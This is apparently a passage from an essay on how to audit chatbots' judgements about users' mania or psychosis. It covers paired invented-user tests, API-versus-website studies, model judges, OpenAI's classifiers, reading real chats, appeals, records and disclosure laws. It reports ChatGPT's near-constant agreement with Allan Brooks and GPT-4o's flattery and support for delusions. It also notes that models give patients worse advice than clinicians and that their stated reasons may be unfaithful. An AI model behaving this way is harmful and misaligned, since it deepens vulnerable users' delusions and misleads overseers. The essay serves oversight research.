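Clinicians can also agree and be wrong. If they have all learned to hear talk of a prophetic calling as a symptom, they will all misjudge a healthy churchgoer who describes one. Including cases with known answers would partly address this problem. Two developers of a stress test for chatbots told Psychiatric Times (2026) that they could use documented cases of harm, along with replies that are obviously bad or obviously appropriate. This would expose a broken test, but it wouldn't help much with the two users in the opening example, whose cases have no obvious answer.

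### The same words from different people

An auditor can work around the missing test by inventing users, putting the same message into several different conversations, and comparing the replies. The message might be "The voice says I have to finish before Sunday."

| Sender | What the conversation already contains | A reasonable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ill user | The voice began last week, and the user has hardly slept since | Asks about the voice and how the user is, and doesn't treat the deadline as real |
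| Novelist | A chapter plan in which a character hears a voice | Helps with the chapter |
| Believer | Years of prayer in a church whose members talk this way, and no recent change in sleep or mood | Helps with the task and doesn't treat the belief as a symptom |

Here the replies should differ. In other sets they should stay the same, for example when the auditor changes only the user's dialect or adds a diagnosis from six years ago. An auditor needs both kinds of set, because an assistant that gave everyone the same reply would pass every set of the second kind while failing to recognize any user who was ill.

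A model's answers to the same message vary, so the auditor has to repeat the test many times. In the earlier example, a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of a religious minority and 1 percent of everyone else. The auditor needs about 280 conversations from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap. Showing that false alarms are very rare takes more conversations. If 3,000 conversations with healthy users produce no false alarms, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.1 percent.

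Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, used a related design on a large scale. They wrote 19 case descriptions, each in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient. They paired each version with each of five treatment questions and put each pair to 41 models three times, which produced 35,055 answers. Many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation, and gave relatives and patients simpler, more hedged advice.

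Because experts disagree about the right treatment, Flathers and colleagues described what the models did without scoring it against correct answers. Their audit can show that models treat people differently, but it mostly can't show who got better advice. They also included two people who probably needed no treatment, one grieving for a spouse who had died three weeks earlier and one under ordinary stress. An audit for mania needs people like these because false alarms can happen only with users who are well.

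The patients' versions had misspellings and missing apostrophes, and the clinicians' versions were in medical shorthand, so a difference in the advice could come from who was speaking or from how they wrote. An audit of judgements about mania should keep the wording identical, because writing style is likely to mislead the assistant.

All such tests are weakened by their use of invented people. A novelist invented by a researcher may be much easier to recognize than a real one, who might paste in three pages of a character's despair without explanation.

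### The app and the model behind it

Most researchers test a model through its API, a connection that lets their programs send it messages. Ordinary users go through an app, where the company may add instructions, filters or memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested whether this makes a difference. Another model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, about conspiracy theories, home-made science, and delusions or mania. Research assistants pasted every message into the ChatGPT website by hand for half of the conversations, and the other half used the API.

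Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, as on the website, and it suggested outside help 40 times less often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the website version behaved somewhat worse. An auditor therefore can't estimate how the website version behaves by testing through the API and applying a standard correction.

The researchers also tested one API model twice, two months apart, and its behaviour completely reversed. An audit result can go out of date without any announcement from the company. Flathers and colleagues could specify the exact version of only five of their 41 models. They accessed the rest through general names, and developers can change which model some of those names refer to without notice.

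Testing the real app is slow, so the website half of the experiment covered only 14 scenarios per model. The research assistants used temporary chats to stop one conversation from affecting the next. This was sensible, but it left out the app's memory, which could carry the manic user's theory from Monday's chat to Friday's.

Auditors should also look at when an assistant acts. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues for assessing the course of a conversation instead of its end point. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most often at turn 4 of 20. A suggestion at turn 4 may be too early for someone who is merely excited, and the user may have forgotten it by turn 20.

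### Models that mark other models

Clinicians can't read thousands of long conversations every time a company updates its model, so researchers increasingly use another model as the judge. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the source of the scoring sheet described earlier, tests how well this works. The team turned published case descriptions of psychosis into 16 messages and collected replies from four models. Two human raters then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, using criteria the team had developed with psychologists and psychiatrists.

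The two raters agreed with a kappa of 0.80. They discussed their disagreements until they had one answer to every question, and the researchers compared three model judges with those answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best (0.75), followed by Qwen (0.68) and Kimi (0.56). A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, so adding the two weaker judges did not help in this case.

These are good results for a narrow task. The questions were specific, and the team had already rewritten the ones raters disagreed on. Each reply answered a single message. All the messages came from people with psychosis, so the study didn't test how a judge would mark an assistant that treated a healthy person as ill.

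The criteria themselves are open to dispute. In this study, a reply that challenged a delusion lost marks because the clinicians thought a challenge might make the user search for more evidence for the delusion. The graders in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* counted pushback as good. If an assistant told the manic user that the theory fails at its second step, it could lose marks in this study and gain them in the other, even if every judge applied the rules perfectly. Resolving this would take evidence about which kind of reply leaves users better off.

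Agreement was also lower when people graded long conversations. The two research assistants' scores correlated at only 0.41 for particular behaviours in each turn and 0.52 for good and bad behaviour overall. Each agreed more closely with a GPT-5 judge than with the other. The model may have been more consistent than either person, but a consistent grader can still be wrong, and in half of the conversations it was grading a version of GPT-5. The main results still held whichever grader the researchers used.

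Model judges can also attribute feelings to the wrong person. In an example on OpenAI's alignment blog, a user asked for help rewriting a message that asked someone for a gift card. The reviewing model flagged the user as possibly distressed because the message described distress. The blog treats the request as a possible scam, in which case the distress may have been included to persuade the recipient.

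### OpenAI's own tools and the Brooks transcripts

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, carried out a different kind of audit. He obtained Allan Brooks's ChatGPT history with Brooks's permission and ran automatic classifiers over it, which OpenAI had developed during research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent as affirming that he was unique.

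The classifiers rate what ChatGPT wrote, so auditors avoid the main obstacle, which is deciding whether Brooks was manic. A psychiatrist and Brooks's therapist could not agree on that. An assistant that agrees with nearly everything a user says for three weeks is doing something wrong, whatever the user's state of mind.

*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler told Fortune OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the problem, but that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Landymore notes that OpenAI had not said whether it used these classifiers on live conversations.

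How alarming the percentages are is hard to judge without a comparison. Adler chose a conversation that had already ended badly. If the same classifiers also found constant agreement in the long chats of people who came to no harm, that agreement would still be a fault in ChatGPT, but it wouldn't have singled out Brooks as someone in trouble. A fuller audit would run the classifiers on a few hundred ordinary chats of similar length.

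### Reading real conversations

Reviewers can also read a sample of the conversations themselves. The sample has to include conversations that the assistant did not flag, because flagged ones cannot reveal missed cases. But missed cases are so rare that a random sample will contain few, if any. The illustrative detector described earlier flags 90 percent of ill users and 1 percent of the rest. In every million users, it leaves about 989,000 unflagged, of whom 70 are ill. A reviewer who read the chats of 10,000 unflagged users would find, on average, fewer than one of those 70.

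Reviewers could find more misses by concentrating on chats that are more likely to contain them, such as very long ones at night, but they would overlook the kinds they didn't expect. They should read only as far as the reply they are judging, because knowing that a user went into hospital the following week would make ordinary enthusiasm look like a warning sign.

OpenAI already has people who read conversations, though mostly for other purposes. When delusional chats were first spreading, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that a small team reviews chats in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and can ban accounts. Trained staff also review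 cases before Trusted Contact sends a notice. None of these reviews, as OpenAI describes them, is meant to find healthy adults whom ChatGPT has treated as ill.

The reviewers may also be overwhelmed. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

An audit needs to follow each flag through to what someone did about it, because even a correct flag doesn't help if nobody acts on it. *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* (Christian) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's automated system had flagged chats by the gunman in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Employees urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided against it. That October,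 *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered another failure to pass on a warning. An auditor who measured only detection would miss both problems.

Reading real chats intrudes on users' privacy. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal details. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) says that the conversations were anonymized, but that OpenAI acknowledges some sensitive information may remain visible. Removing names would do little to protect the manic user, because anyone who knows them could recognize them from their theory, job and quarrel with a sister.

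### Asking users later

Insight often returns after mania, so a user may be the best judge of the assistant's replies two months later. A company could ask a random sample of users whether they had been unwell at the time, whether the assistant had treated them as though they were, and whether its replies had helped. The sample should include people who were never flagged. If the company surveyed only flagged users, those invited could infer that they had been flagged, and the survey would miss anyone whose illness the system had overlooked.

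A follow-up survey of users comes closer than any other method to measuring what matters, such as whether people slept, kept their jobs or got help. But the answers would be incomplete. Users who felt insulted may have left, and those who became most ill may be in hospital or too ashamed to reply. Some people never come to think they were ill, while others may accept a doctor's account and then reinterpret a good week as a symptom. A survey also can't show what would have happened if the assistant had replied differently. That would take a randomized trial, such as one comparing asking about sleep once with not asking.

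### Reasons, second opinions and appeals

Medicine and law have never had a perfect test of capacity, so they rely partly on procedures that make mistakes easier to notice and correct. In England, detaining someone for psychiatric assessment normally requires recommendations from two doctors and an application from a specially trained professional, and the patient can appeal to a tribunal. Capacity assessors must record their reasons. Declining to write a page is far less serious than detaining someone, so an assistant needs much lighter versions of these procedures.

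One honest sentence in the chat would usually be enough to put the assistant's reasons in writing. For example, "I'm not adding to the theory tonight because you've said you no longer need sleep" gives the user something specific to dispute, and they might answer that they were joking.

A second model could check the judgment before any drastic step, such as contacting a relative. This works well only if the two models make different mistakes. The illustrative detector raises 9,993 false alarms per million users. If a second detector were equally accurate and its errors were independent, requiring both to agree would cut the false alarms to about 100, but it would also cut the number of ill users caught from 630 to 567. If the second model were trained on similar data and wrongly flagged the same novelists and night workers, nearly all of the 9,993 false alarms would remain. A human reviewer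 is more likely to make different mistakes, but may not be available overnight.

An appeal should go to someone who hasn't seen the first verdict. The manic user will object at least as often as the researcher, so the number of objections is a poor measure of the error rate. The share of objections that reviewers uphold is a better one. But appeals won't catch an assistant that secretly gives worse answers.

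Companies would also have to staff the process properly. Adler reports that when Brooks complained to OpenAI that ChatGPT had caused him severe psychological harm, he got some automated messages, and then the support team told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He asked for the case to be sent to the safety or legal team and received a general message about hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. A third attempt, with files of excerpts, did no better. Brooks was complaining about a miss, but someone complaining about a false alarm would presumably have received the same replies.

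### What the record should hold

None of this works unless the assistant leaves a record that a reviewer can check. It could be short. For the tired researcher, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signs seen | "Three hours a night since Saturday"; asked not to hear about rest |
| Other explanations considered | Paper due at noon; says they feel exhausted; accepted a correction to step two |
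| Response chosen | Asked once how they felt on waking, then continued |
| User's objection | "I know I'm tired, stop quizzing me" |
| Version | Model, instructions and date |

The second row matters most for catching false alarms, because it makes the assistant look for reasons why the user might be well. The entries contain no diagnosis and quote the user where possible, which also makes them easier to check. OpenAI rated its own safety summaries lower for factual accuracy than for relevance.

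A model's written reasons may not be what produced its reply. An auditor can test this by removing the warning sign given as a reason and running the conversation again. If the stated reason was the user's lack of sleep, but the model responds in exactly the same way when the user has slept well, something else caused the response.

A serious drawback is that the record amounts to a small psychiatric file on someone who never asked for one. Most of these files would concern healthy people if the assistant made one for every flag. A note that somebody stopped sleeping and believed they had changed physics could hurt them in a custody dispute, even without the word "manic".

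The assistant should therefore keep a full record only when it overrides the user because of a judgement about their state, or when it contacts someone else. It wouldn't keep the entry for the researcher above, since it asked a question and carried on. Users should be able to read their records, correct them and delete them, and the assistant shouldn't see them in later chats. After a few months the company could delete the text and keep only the totals. This would make some errors impossible to investigate, but that seems acceptable.

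Privacy also limits what an audit can learn about discrimination. To find out whether an assistant misjudges members of one religion more often, a company would need to know its users' religions. Testing with invented users is better because nobody has to disclose anything.

### What the law makes companies report

Most of this information is available only to the companies, which can choose what to publish. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies will be more inclined to release analyses that reflect well on them. Some laws now require disclosure, but they focus on suicide and serious harm.

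California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots", a category that may include some general assistants. As enacted, it requires operators to report every year, starting in July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how many times they referred users to crisis services and on their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify users. Operators don't have to report anything about mania or psychosis, or how many of the referrals went to people who didn't need one.

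New York's law on AI companions requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, but it doesn't require an annual count. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's health. An incident might qualify if an assistant missed signs of illness and the user ended up in hospital, but not if it needlessly told a researcher to see a doctor.

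Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closest to requiring companies to count false alarms. Online services that moderate users' content automatically must publish indicators of how accurate their systems are and how often those systems may be wrong. Platforms must also give users reasons for removing their posts and let them complain through a process that isn't fully automated. But the law covers how services handle content that users post, and it doesn't clearly apply to an assistant's decision about what to write.

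A similar rule for assistants could require companies to have independent reviewers check a random sample of overrides, and to publish the share the reviewers considered mistaken along with the misses found in unflagged chats. If the rule counted only referrals, a company could look careful by giving a helpline number to everyone who mentions getting little sleep one night.
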